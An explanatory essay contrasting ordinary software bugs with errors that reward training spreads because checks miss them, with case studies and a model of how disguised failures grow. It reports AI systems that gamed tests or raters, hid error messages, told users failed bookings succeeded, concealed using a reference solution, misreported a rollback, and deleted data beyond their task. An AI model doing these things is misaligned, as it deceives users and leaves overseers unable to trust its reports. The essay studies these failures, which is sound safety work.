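# Why optimising a system to make its errors hard to detect differs from ordinary software bugs

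## Bugs, training and the checks that judge both

A software bug is a mistake in a program, or in the specification of what it should do, that makes the program do something nobody wanted. Some bugs have always escaped notice, but machine learning adds a different source of unnoticed errors. Developers train many AI systems by trial and error, scoring what the system produces and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. When the scoring overlooks some kind of error, that error can score as well as correct work, or better, and training can then spread it, though nobody intends this. Both kinds of error lead to wrong results that look right, but they arise differently, and this affects how far a passed test can be trusted and what it takes to fix the error.

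Suppose a script runs every night to delete database tables left over from testing. Its author mistypes a name, and the script deletes the table of customer orders. Now suppose an AI assistant installs software on users' computers, and its developers train it on ratings from people who read a log of its work. Some installations fail, and raters mark the assistant down when they see an error message in the log. Occasionally the assistant happens to run a command in a form that discards error messages, so the log looks clean and the rating is higher. After enough training, the assistant discards error messages routinely. The installation example comes from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024), a mathematical study of what happens when raters see only part of what a system does.

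The typing mistake that deleted the orders table had nothing to do with who would notice it. It would have been the same whether this set off an alarm within seconds or nobody opened the table for a year. Visibility does affect how long a bug survives, since engineers repair what they notice. The assistant, by contrast, throws away error messages partly because the raters don't see them. If the raters saw the complete output of every command it runs, throwing away the messages would no longer earn a better rating, and nothing in the ratings would push training towards it.

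### From mistake to failure

Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* describes four steps from a bug to the trouble it causes. First, a programmer puts a defect (Zeller's word for a bug) into the code. Second, some input makes the program execute the defective line. Third, the line corrupts part of the program's state, the values it holds in memory. Zeller calls the corrupted part an infection. Fourth, the infection produces a failure, which is wrong behaviour that someone outside the program could observe. In the clean-up script, the defect is the mistyped name. It has no effect until the script reaches that line and holds the wrong name in memory. The script then sends the delete command, which deletes the orders.

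The chain can break at any link. The bad line may be in a branch of the program that never runs, or a later line may overwrite the wrong name before anything uses it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues), the standard reference for this vocabulary, describes the same chain as fault, error and failure. It calls a fault dormant until some input activates it.

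Failures also differ in how noticeable they are. If the shop's website queries the orders table and the table is missing, the failure is loud, because the database returns an error, pages stop loading and the engineer's phone rings. If the script had instead deleted an archive that only the yearly audit reads, the shop would have run normally for months. A silent failure is one that produces no crash, error message or alarm, whatever its cause. (Avižienis and colleagues call this an unsignaled failure and reserve "silent failure" for the narrower case of a system that stops delivering any output.) They add that failure detection can itself fail, by raising a false alarm or missing a real loss of service.

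Such machinery is one example of a check, which is anything that judges an output, such as a test suite, a human rater or another AI model. A hidden error is a wrong result that the check in use accepts as right. An error can be hidden without being silent. If a program prints a warning to a file that no test reads, it has reported the failure, but the error is still hidden from the tests. "Hidden" therefore always means hidden from a particular check, and an error that passes a test suite may be obvious to the first person who looks at the result.

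All of this assumes that somebody can say what the right result is, which is harder than it sounds. Avižienis and colleagues note that a system can comply with its written specification and still be unacceptable to its users, because the specification failed to describe what they needed. People may recognise such a failure only from its consequences, and may disagree about whether it is a failure. Zeller writes, "In the absence of a formal specification, there are no errors, only surprises". AI assistants mostly lack a formal specification because nobody can write down in full what a helpful answer is, so the check takes its place during training.

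### Training by reward

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) contains a short description of how the company trains the models behind ChatGPT. After the model has learned from a large body of text and from examples of good answers, the developers do the following, many times over:

1. They give the model a prompt and have it write several responses.
2. They rate each response.
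3. They adjust the model so that responses like the higher-rated ones become more likely and responses like the lower-rated ones less likely.

The rating is the reward, the score that training pushes a system to raise. The adjustments change the policy, the system's rule for choosing what to do in each situation. For a language model, the policy is a set of probabilities over what to write next. Rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent and unrewarded behaviour rarer, an effect called selection. The same scheme works outside language. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of first-hand anecdotes about AI systems that surprised their makers, gives the example of a household robot that earns positive reward for moving a mug towards the sink and negative reward for breaking it.

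The training adjustment doesn't depend on why a response scored well. If a rater gives the same score to the log of a successful installation and the log of a failed one whose error message was discarded, training reinforces both responses equally.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, ran a loop of this kind on an actual language model. They began with a small model that had already been trained to behave safely. In each round, it talked to simulated users, and the researchers labelled the conversations that pleased or displeased those users most and updated the model on the labels. In one setting, the assistant had to book tickets with a tool that returned an error, which the user could not see. Users tended to give bad ratings when the assistant mentioned the error. Within a few rounds, it was telling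 users that their bookings had gone through. The training method simply relied on random variation in the model's responses and kept what scored well. A language model played the users, so the experiment shows how such ratings affect a model but not how often real users would give them.

### Who or what does the scoring

Human feedback is the check in the installation example. People compare two responses and pick the better one, or press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, and training turns those choices into reward. Human raters can recognise qualities that nobody knows how to program, but they are slow, they tire, and they often see only part of what the system did. Their choices also reflect their tastes. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that it had trained with users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an additional reward signal. The model became markedly more flattering,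 and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting the flattery, and that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

Automated tests are programs that run the system's output and compare the result with an expected one. Developers use them mostly for code and mathematics, where a right answer is easy to verify. They are fast and use few resources, but they check only what they are written to check. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a test of how reliably AI agents carry out repairs, records agents that tried to pass the checks with a temporary recovery instead of a durable fix. A test that checks only whether the service is running again would accept either.

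The third kind of check is a model judge, a language model that grades the output. A judge can assess things no test can express, at a fraction of the cost of a person. *Incident-Arena* used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after the fact to rate how suspicious each agent's conduct looked, from 0 to 1. But a judge is also a trained system with its own errors. In *EvalSafetyGap*, a survey of 373 studies on evaluating language models, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) warn that grading models with models adds uncertainty unless someone anchors the grades to human judgement or to the task.

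Each of these checks measures a stand-in for what the developers care about. In reward hacking, a system exploits the gap between the two by getting a high reward without achieving the task's purpose. According to *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), researchers have treated reward hacking as a practical safety problem for about a decade, and it grows as training optimises harder for an imperfect measure.

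Reward hacking is not always hidden. Dharna and colleagues retell a well-known case in which researchers trained an agent to play a boat-racing game, using the game's score as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly, hitting three targets as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but scored on average 20 percent more than human players. Anyone watching could see that this was wrong, but the score was the only check. Dharna and colleagues also describe a simulated robot hand trained to grasp objects, with people judging its success on a screen. It learned to place its claw between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. In this case, the error was hidden from the people who were supposed to catch it. The researchers dealt with this by adding visual cues to help them judge depth.

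Ordinary bugs can make reward hacking possible, because a system under pressure to score well can exploit them. In an early version of one *Incident-Arena* task, an agent used a flaw in the test environment to run its own commands on the machine that did the grading. The flaw was a plain mistake, like the mistyped table name.

### No intent required

The process described so far doesn't require a mind with a plan, though words like "hide" and "deceive" suggest one. Scott Emmons, who wrote the installation paper with Lang and others, told Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons* that their definition of deceptive behaviour is deliberately "agnostic to the agent's internal mental processes". It rests on trial and error. They discussed a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of its owner, who wrongly concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. The robot need not know this. If the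 owner's mistake never affects the ratings, training won't tend to produce more door-opening, but if the owner rewards the robot for the supposed cleaning, training will make it more common. Emmons also compares the behaviour to his childhood habit of sweeping dirt under the furniture so that he could go and play. That child wanted something and knew what his parents could see, but the formal definition requires neither.

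Other work uses the term less strictly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives a model judge written instructions to assign a low but non-zero score to answers with minor elements "suggesting some awareness of how the evaluation works". Awareness may be a useful clue for a judge, but making it part of the definition would exclude the boat, the robot hand and the installation assistant, since none of those cases requires it.

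Older classifications leave little room for concealment without a concealer. Avižienis and colleagues put Trojan horses, programs that carry a harmful function under a harmless appearance, among the malicious faults, which somebody introduces in order to do harm. Foretellix's *When is misalignment just a bug?*, an essay from a company that makes verification tools for self-driving vehicles, lists six imagined failures of a medical AI, running roughly from systems that do not know they are doing wrong to systems that know it and hide it. The assistant that discards error messages combines the hiding of the last cases with the ignorance of the first. (The essay itself warns that the ordering is superficial.)

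Some models seem to represent that they are being graded. Foretellix cites Anthropic's published report on its Claude Fable 5 model, in which a coding agent found a finished reference solution, recognised that the task was graded, used the solution, and did not mention this in its report to the user. Such cases raise further questions, but the argument does not depend on them. Saying that training "rewards concealment" means only that outputs which conceal errors score well and therefore become more frequent, without any claim about the model's mind.

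The installation assistant's failure did begin with a bug, since having people rate installations from a partial log is a mistake in the specification. Foretellix argues that many such failures are bug-like in their engineering, because the system did what its developers asked for and they asked for the wrong thing. But nobody wrote the command that throws the error messages away. Training selected it from everything else the assistant might have done because the raters could not see what the command did.

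Three questions remain about both kinds of error: where hidden errors come from and what makes them more or less common, how much an observer can learn about a system from clean-looking results, and what repairing an error changes.

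## How failures in ordinary programs come to light or stay silent

Zeller's chain from defect to failure includes three conditions for seeing a bug: the faulty code runs, it corrupts the program's state, and the corruption reaches an output. The fourth condition is that someone looks at that output. The software researcher Jeffrey Voas turned the first three into quantities a tester can estimate.

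### The odds of seeing a bug

*PIE* (Voas, 1992) defines three probabilities for each section of a program. Execution is the probability that the section runs. Infection is the probability that running it affects the program's data in memory. Propagation is the probability that the affected data changes the output. A later textbook version, the RIP model (reachability, infection, propagation), keeps the same three conditions.

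Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on Failed Error Propagation in Java Programs*, describe how testers get the numbers. Testers run the program and count how often it reaches a given line. They plant artificial mistakes in that line to see how often the program's state changes. They also corrupt the state directly to see how often the output changes.

Suppose a faulty line runs on one input in ten, corrupts the program's state in half of those runs, and affects the output in a fifth of the runs with corrupted state. The bug then produces a wrong output on one input in a hundred (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01). Even then, nobody learns of it unless a fourth condition holds, which is that a check examines that output and detects the error.

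Jahangirova and colleagues illustrate a break at the propagation step with a small function. This is a simplified version in Python:

```
def f(x):
    x = 3 * x    # the bug: this should be x + 2
    x = x % 4    # keep the remainder after dividing by 4
    return x
```

| Input | Value after the first line | Correct value | Result | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
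| 5 | 15 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

On input 1, the faulty line runs but happens to give the right value. On input 4, the wrong value reaches the output, and any test that checks the output against the right answer catches it. On input 5, the program holds 15 where it should hold 7, but both numbers leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, so the function returns the correct result. Every odd input gives a correct result, because 3x and x + 2 differ by 2(x − 1), which is a multiple of 4 whenever x is odd. Tests on 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 would therefore all pass despite the fault.

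The second line removes the evidence of the mistake in the first, but nobody wrote it for that reason. A programmer who had written the first line correctly would have written the same second line.

How often real bugs disappear like this depends on how far the check is from the mistake. Jahangirova and colleagues took 386 real bugs from six Java projects and compared the faulty and repaired versions step by step over 258,372 test runs. They first checked the result of the method (a self-contained piece of code, like the function above) that contained the bug. In 54 percent of the runs, the error was visible from outside the method. In the rest, the faulty code ran without corrupting anything, so none was a case like input 5.

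They then ran a complete program, the Closure Compiler, which shortens JavaScript files, and checked only the finished file. Of 528 runs, 80 percent produced a visibly different file, while in 11.4 percent the program's state was corrupt at some point but the file came out right. Those runs involve only four bugs, so the exact figure means little, but the direction makes sense because each additional step between a mistake and the check is another chance to erase the mistake's effects. Getting the bugs to trigger at all was a bigger obstacle. Thousands of files from popular projects triggered only 22 of the compiler's 132 bugs.

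### GitLab's deleted database

GitLab, which hosts software projects, had an obvious failure and a silent one on the same night in January 2017. Its *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) describes both.

GitLab.com kept its live database on a main server and a standby copy on a second. One evening, heavy load, some of it from spam, made the copy fall behind until the copying stopped. To restart it, the engineers had to empty the standby server's data directory and copy everything again, but the copying tool hung and printed nothing useful. It was waiting for the main server to start sending, which is normal for that tool, but GitLab's instructions didn't mention this. At about 23:30 one engineer guessed that leftover files were in the way and tried to delete the directory again, but ran the command on the main server by mistake. The engineer noticed within a second or two and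 stopped the command, but by then only about 4.5 GB of some 300 GB remained, according to GitLab's first notice about the incident.

The engineers looked for the database backups that a daily job should have been saving to Amazon's storage service, but the storage was empty. The job used version 9.2 of the backup program, while the database ran on version 9.6, and the program stops with an error when the two differ. The job ran on a server that held no database, so the software there could not detect which version it needed and defaulted to the older one. The job was set up to send an email whenever it failed, but the receiving mail server rejected the emails because they lacked a required form of authentication.

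GitLab's backup program stopped with an error message, but the message was lost before it reached the staff. GitLab writes that the backups "failed silently", which is true only from the staff's point of view. The first three conditions for visibility held, and only the fourth failed.

Luckily, an engineer had taken an extra snapshot of the database about six hours earlier for an unrelated test, and GitLab restored the service from that. Copying the data back took around 18 hours. GitLab estimates that it lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. It says nobody had tested the backups because no one was responsible for testing them.

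As with the mistyped table name, neither failure depended on whether anyone was watching. With nobody at the screen, the command would have deleted more data, and the backup program would have stopped with the same error even if the emails had arrived. To make such failures easier to notice, GitLab planned to monitor the backups, test them automatically by restoring them, and change the command prompt to show more clearly which server an engineer is working on.

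### AI agents that deleted data

Training shapes what an AI agent does, but agents also have accidents of the GitLab kind. Two of them made the news in 2026.

PocketOS makes software for car rental companies. In April its founder, Jer Crane, reported that a coding agent had deleted the company's database in nine seconds. The agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. According to *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* (Mallett, 2026), the agent was doing a routine task and deleted the data while trying to fix a mismatch in login credentials. Mallett does not say who noticed first, but the failure could hardly have gone unnoticed, because the outage lasted 30 hours and cut rental companies off from their bookings and customer records. PocketOS recovered the data two days later.

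When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it listed the safety rules it had broken and wrote that it should have asked first. This reply, which newspapers like to call a confession, is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model answers such a question by writing a plausible explanation, which may not match what led to the deletion. The account of what the agent did and wrote also comes from Crane.

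The September case is less certain. A developer alleged in a Reddit post that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, as TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* notes. The fullest account, Antipov's (2026) Russian-language *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов*, says that nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

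According to the developer's analysis, as Antipov reports it, things went wrong in these steps:

1. The developer asked the agent to update a mirror, a second copy of the project.
2. The existing script could not update the mirror in place, so the agent wrote a new script to delete the old copy first.
3. The old copy contained 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows feature that looks like a folder but leads to another place on the disk.
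4. The script followed the junctions into the live project and deleted the files it found there, along with part of the project's version history.

The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions, only 7,332 of them from the old copy. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the same cause. The developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere.

Here the agent itself reported the failure. According to Fadilpašić (2026) in *'I broke something'*, once the script had finished, the agent told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something, and apologised.

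Human programmers also write scripts that mistakenly follow a link into the wrong folder. If the developer's account is right, the junction bug was an ordinary bug, except that an AI agent wrote the script. The PocketOS deletion is a little different because the command did what the agent intended, and the mistake was deciding to run it. But neither account suggests that the agent deleted data because nobody would see it, or that it tried to cover up the deletion afterwards.

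Other failures reported the same year seem just as mundane. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* mentions a variable collision, in which two parts of a program use one name for different things. In the same site's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*, the agent mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and replied, "Sorry, typo".

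These cases establish that a trained system can fail like an ordinary program. They don't show how often agents make mistakes that nobody sees, because only noticed mistakes, such as a lost database, make the news. Agents also don't always admit their mistakes. In 2025 an agent from the company Replit deleted a user's database and then wrongly told the user that a rollback was impossible.

### Errors that programs report and people mishandle

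A random sample is a better guide to what is typical. In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) drew 198 serious failures at random from the problem reports of five widely used systems for storing and processing data: Cassandra, HBase, HDFS, Hadoop MapReduce and Redis. All five are distributed systems, which spread their work over many machines and should survive the loss of any one. Of the failures, 48 were catastrophic, meaning they cut off all or most users or lost most of the data.

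In 76 percent of these failures, the system printed an explicit error message about the failure, and in 84 percent the logs recorded every event that had triggered it. But this evidence was easy to miss. When the researchers reproduced 73 of the failures, the systems logged a median of 824 messages per failure, even on a minimal setup.

In 92 percent of the catastrophic failures, the software had detected and correctly signalled an initial, non-fatal error, but the code that should have handled it made things worse. In one HBase failure, the program was splitting a large table in two. It removed the old entry, failed to create the new ones, and caught the resulting error. The error-handling code only wrote "split failed" to the log, so the data was lost. The fix was to make the program try again.

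Simple tests of the error-handling code would have revealed the mistake in 58 percent of the catastrophic failures. In 35 percent the mistake was trivial. The error handler was empty or only wrote to the log, shut down the whole system over a minor problem, or contained a note such as "TODO" in place of code. Yuan and colleagues built a tool that searches for these patterns, and it found 121 new bugs in nine systems whose developers already used other bug-finding tools.

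The 2014 sample is biased because it includes only failures that users noticed and reported, which leaves out errors that never bothered anyone. Most of the reported failures were easy to diagnose once somebody read the logs. The share with an explicit message also varies with the type of software. An earlier study by the same research group found such messages in only 43 percent of failures in programs that run on a single machine, such as the Apache web server.

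### When the monitor and the user disagree

Large computer systems have automatic monitors. A common kind checks for heartbeats, which are short messages that a component sends at regular intervals to show that it is still running. If the heartbeats stop, the monitor restarts or replaces the component. But the part of a program that sends heartbeats may keep working while the part that serves users is stuck.

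In *Gray Failure*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2017) studied gray failures in Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. They define a gray failure as one in which at least one user, either a person or another program, finds a system unhealthy while the system's own monitor shows it as healthy.

| | Monitor observes no problem | Monitor observes a problem |
|---|---|---|
| **User observes no problem** | Healthy, or a fault with no effect yet | Early warning, or a false alarm |
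| **User observes a problem** | Gray failure | Detected failure, such as a crash |

In one kind of incident, a virtual machine (a simulated computer that a customer rents) lost its network connection because of a faulty driver. Its heartbeats still reached the monitor through another program on the same physical computer, bypassing the broken connection. The monitor therefore kept recording the machine as healthy, and no one responded until the customer complained.

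Gray failures can also cause safety measures to make a problem worse. In another Azure incident, a storage server was running out of space, but a reporting bug hid this from the program that decides where to put new data. The program kept sending data to the full server, which crashed, restarted, and received more data. Eventually a monitor detected the repeated crashes and removed the server. This left less space on the remaining servers, some of which then failed in the same way, and the failures spread through the service.

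Spare equipment can have a similar effect. Suppose a data centre has n central switches, any of which can carry a message, and one of them occasionally drops messages without reporting it. A front-end server contacts m other servers to answer each request. The probability that at least one of those messages passes through the bad switch is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m. With 4 switches and 20 servers, this is 1 − 0.75^20, or 99.7 percent, so nearly every request is at risk of delay. If the switch had crashed outright, the network would have routed messages around it. Adding switches also increases the number that can fail this way.

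Users notice a gray failure, but the monitor does not detect it. Huang and colleagues write that such failures are behind most of the cloud incidents they have seen, and seven years later Li and Huang (2024) were still presenting new Azure case studies in *Gray Failure*, a conference talk. The monitor misses these failures because of where its designers placed it, and it would miss them even if heartbeats had no consequences for anyone. The main remedy Huang and colleagues propose is to observe more things from more places. They would have caught the network fault earlier by reading the counters inside the virtual machine, where network traffic dropped soon after the fault began.

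### Observability and the extra log line

Engineers call this property observability. The word comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines, where Rudolf Kalman defined it precisely around 1960. A system is observable in his sense if its outputs over some period, together with any known inputs, are enough to work out its internal state.

A train moves at constant speed along a straight track. Its state consists of its position p and its speed v, and one second later its position is p + v. If a sensor reports the position, two readings taken a second apart are enough to determine the state, because the difference between them is the speed. If the sensor reports only the speed, no number of readings will show where the train is. The state is therefore observable with a position sensor but not with a speed sensor.

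Kalman's theory provides a general test of whether a system of this type is observable. The state is a list of n numbers x that changes from one moment to the next as x(t+1) = A·x(t), and the sensor reading is y(t) = C·x(t), where A and C are matrices. The system is observable exactly when the matrices C, CA, CA² and so on up to CAⁿ⁻¹, stacked into one matrix, have n linearly independent rows. For the train, n is 2. The position sensor gives the rows (1, 0) and (1, 1), which are independent. The speed sensor gives (0, 1) twice, which leaves the position undetermined.

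In software the term is looser. *Paper Review* (2025), a blog post about the gray failure study, describes observability as a measure of how well someone can understand a system's internal state from the signals it emits. It is a matter of degree, because nobody has equations for a whole cloud service. Engineers usually collect three kinds of signal:

- Logs are dated records of single events, such as the error message from GitLab's backup program.
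- Metrics are numbers measured over time, such as the traffic counters in Azure's virtual machines.
- Traces follow one request through all the programs that handle it and show where it got stuck.

The small function from earlier has the same problem as the train with only a speed sensor. Its output is 3 whether the intermediate value was 15 or 7, so nobody can detect the error from the output alone. A programmer can make the error visible by adding `print(x)` after the first line. On input 5 the program now prints 15, and anyone who expects 7 sees the mistake.

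This works because the new line does not change the bug. The function still multiplies by 3 where it should add 2, and it still returns 3. The programmer keeps the original output and gains a second one. The same approach works for most of the failures in the sample from Yuan and colleagues. Of these, 74 percent are deterministic, meaning that the right sequence of inputs always produces them, and they still occur after an engineer adds log messages or attaches a debugging tool. The assistant that learned to discard error messages is a harder case, because further training in which raters see a new log can change its behaviour.

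Some ordinary bugs, called heisenbugs after the physicist Werner Heisenberg, seem to react when someone investigates them. Most involve timing. Suppose two parts of a program run at once, and each reads a counter, adds one and writes the result back. If both read 7 before either has written, both write 8, and one of the additions is lost. Whether this happens can depend on a few millionths of a second. Writing a log message takes time, which may keep the two parts from overlapping. Yuan and colleagues warn that a single added log statement can make such a failure stop appearing. In their sample, 20 of the 198 failures came from parts of a program interfering with each other in this way.

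Even a heisenbug is affected only by the delay that logging adds. A pause of the same length that recorded nothing would have the same effect, and a log message can hide the bug whether or not anyone reads it. Delays can also expose bugs. Yuan and colleagues reproduced the hardest of these failures by adding pauses to the code, which made the bugs appear.

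## Why testing filters errors while training can multiply the ones it misses

Ordinary testing also leaves behind the bugs it cannot detect. Boris Beizer called this the pesticide paradox in his textbook *Software Testing Techniques* (1990), after the insects that survive when a farmer sprays a field. In a passage excerpted in textarcana's *Boris Beizer on why test suites wear out* (2011), he writes that every method of preventing or finding bugs "leaves a residue of subtler bugs" against which it is useless. This is a serious objection to distinguishing debugging from training, since both seem to end with errors that are hard to detect.

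Beizer's corollary strengthens the objection. He writes that test suites become less effective because programmers who get feedback on their bugs change their habits and make fewer of those mistakes. The programmers adapt to the check, much as a policy does in training.

But a programmer whose bug slips past the tests hears nothing about it, and so has no reason to write more bugs like it. Feedback makes the known kinds of bug rarer and leaves the unknown kinds about as common as before. In training, a missed error earns reward, and training then makes whatever produced it more common. (A programmer paid by the number of tests passed would be closer to the trained system.)

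### One round of filtering

Suppose a system produces 100 outputs. Fifty are right, 40 have errors that a check catches, and 10 have errors it misses. Discarding every output that fails the check leaves 60, of which 10, or about 17 percent, are wrong.

The check didn't create any hidden errors. There were ten before and there are ten now. They rose from 10 percent of the outputs to 17 percent, and from a fifth of all the errors to all of them, because the 40 visible failures were discarded. If engineers repair those failures instead, 90 outputs are right and the same ten are wrong. Running the check again changes nothing, because everything left already passes.

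Training repeats the choice, each time on new outputs from a policy that the previous round has changed. Repetition doesn't by itself favour hidden errors. If training made each of the 60 passing outputs more likely by the same factor, there would still be five right answers for every hidden error after any number of rounds.

Training makes hidden errors more common only if the behaviour that produces them passes more often than the alternatives. A policy cannot guarantee a right answer, because genuine attempts at the task sometimes fail. Suppose the 50 right answers and the 40 visible failures all came from genuine attempts, while the ten hidden errors came from a habit of making failures look like successes. The genuine attempts passed 50 times out of 90, or 56 percent of the time, and the habit passed every time. Training that favours whichever approach passes more often will favour the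 habit.

### How the odds grow

Here, an honest attempt is an output that comes from trying to do the task and leaves any failure visible. It passes the check with probability s. A disguised failure is an output that does not do the task but looks as though it does. It passes with probability q. Both terms describe outputs, not motives.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse training on imperfect checks with equations that biologists use for natural selection. One version of their update rule has two steps:

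1. Multiply the probability of each behaviour by exp(ηA), where A is how far the behaviour's average reward lies above the average for all behaviours. The learning rate η sets how strongly one round changes the policy.
2. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

With only two behaviours, it is easiest to follow the odds, meaning the share of disguised failures divided by the share of honest attempts. The rescaling cancels out in this ratio, and so does the overall average. If a pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0, each round multiplies the odds by exp(η(q − s)). After t rounds:

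```
odds = starting odds × exp(ηt(q − s))
```

Suppose honest attempts pass 35 percent of the time (s = 0.35), and only when they are right. Suppose also that disguised failures start at 1 percent of outputs and pass 90 percent of the time (q = 0.9), and that η is 1.

| Round | Disguised failures | Outputs that pass | Outputs that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 36% | 35% |
| 4 | 8% | 40% | 32% |
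| 8 | 45% | 60% | 19% |
| 12 | 88% | 83% | 4% |
| 16 | 98.5% | 89% | 0.5% |
| 20 | 99.8% | 90% | 0.06% |

After about 8 rounds, the system disguises its errors as often as it answers honestly, and after 20 it does so almost every time. The pass rate climbs from 36 to 90 percent while right answers almost disappear, so developers who saw only the pass rate would think that training was going well.

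The check would also have looked excellent before training. At that point, most wrong outputs are genuine attempts at the task that visibly failed, so the check accepts only 1.4 percent of wrong outputs. By round 20, the same check accepts about 90 percent of them, because training has changed which errors the system produces.

Suppose a better check catches 70 percent of disguised failures, so that q is 0.30. Since q is smaller than s, the odds shrink by about 5 percent each round. Disguise falls to 0.4 percent after 20 rounds and eventually disappears.

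The same improved check can fail on a harder task. If honest attempts pass only 5 percent of the time, a disguise that passes 30 percent of the time is rewarded more often, and it catches up with honest attempts after about 18 rounds. Hard tasks and weak checks both favour disguise, so a check's error rate alone can't predict which behaviour training will favour. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty checks in training, similarly reports that when a policy can tamper with its own check, the tampering succeeds most easily where honest reward is scarce.

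Starting out rare does little to stop a disguise in this model. With the original check, a disguise that starts at one output in a hundred catches up after about 8 rounds, and one that starts at one in a million catches up after about 25.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds s and q fixed, but training is meant to raise s. If honest attempts improve quickly enough to pass more often than disguised failures, disguise declines again. However, q can also rise, because training favours the disguises that work best. The outcome can depend on which rises first.

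Growth from a rare start is also slower in practice than the formula suggests. Rad and colleagues model GRPO, a common training method that has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and scores each against the others. The plain version of their model also multiplies the growth rate of the odds by p(1 − p), where p is the share of disguise. At a share of 1 percent, this factor is about 0.01, because training can seldom reinforce a behaviour that seldom occurs. The disguise still grows, but it stays rare for much longer.

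A behaviour with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero, since there is nothing to multiply. A very rare behaviour may never appear in the answers sampled during training. It may also vanish by chance, which Rad and colleagues compare to genetic drift in small populations. Many developers also add a penalty for moving too far from the original model, which can stop a behaviour's growth partway.

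Rad and colleagues' results look more reassuring than the table above. They find that accuracy falls only when the check accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. When they trained a small model on Python programming tasks and flipped some of the rewards at random, accuracy rose or fell as this rule predicts. But random flips give every wrong answer the same chance of passing, so the policy cannot learn to produce wrong answers that pass more often than others. In the worked example, the check initially accepts every right answer and 1.4 percent of wrong ones, which is far below the point where their rule predicts that accuracy will fall. Disguised failures still take over, because that 1.4 percent is an average over failures that never pass and failures that nearly always do.

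### Experiments with faulty checks

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) compared random and repeatable mistakes. The researchers trained two small language models to add and subtract decimal numbers, a task that can be checked perfectly, and deliberately introduced errors into the check. They set the difficulty so that the models began with about 20 percent of answers right and reached about 90 percent when trained with the perfect check.

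Moderate random errors in the check mostly slowed learning. Results were worse when the check accepted any wrong answer close enough to the right one. By about step 50 of 500, nearly every wrong answer was close enough to pass. Almost every output then received the same reward, so the model learned little from further training, and its accuracy stalled below the level it reached with a perfect check.

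In other runs, the check accepted any output that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the models began with it and then gave mostly correct working, and accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent in the run that Gupta and Joshi cite. When the word was "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a perfect check, because the model had learned to write something resembling a Python program, followed by an invented result.

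To find out why the words differed, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases. Among phrases that usually came with wrong answers, those that were common at the start made accuracy collapse, while those that were rare at the start tended to disappear during training, even though the check rewarded them every time. Rarity should only have delayed them, according to the growth formula. They may have disappeared because the slow start described above gives honest attempts time to improve first. Gupta and Joshi add that a trigger that worked only half the time did not spread.

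Wrongful rejections had a different effect. In one run, the check rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and the other inserted repetitive English words that caused the language-identification program to misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic. Training moves a model away from outputs that the check wrongly rejects and towards outputs that it wrongly accepts, so wrongful rejections tend to become rarer and wrongful acceptances more common.

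Egashira and colleagues planted the errors they studied. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, looked at errors in tests that people actually use and found that these errors did not spread. The tests come with a collection of short programming tasks, with an average of only about three tests per task. Another project has written about a hundred extra tests for each task. Zhang trained copies of a small model on 250 of the tasks, using the original tests as the reward for some copies and the extra tests for others.

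With the original tests, the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests showed no clear trend, at 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last. In two other small models, the share stayed flat or fell. Doubling the length of training did not raise it either. The leaky tests also did little harm to ability. On new tasks, the models trained on the extra tests did only 0.2 percentage points better than those trained on the leaky ones, and Zhang estimates that the gap is likely no more than 0.75 points.

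Zhang examined all 2,821 such programs from the main model and judged that nearly half were actually wrong, not false alarms from the extra tests. Untrained models already made the same mistakes, and no common trick explained them. On the task that contributed most to the problem, all 55 programs confirmed as wrong were different. They look like genuine attempts to solve the task that happened to fail in places the tests did not reach. When a right program and a wrong one both pass, they earn the same reward, so training does not favour either. This is close to the example of the 60 surviving outputs, where the ratio never changes.

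In about 12 percent of the groups of answers where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed them failed the extra ones, so training rewarded only suspect code. Larger models or much longer training might amplify such errors more, and Zhang's experiments do not rule this out.

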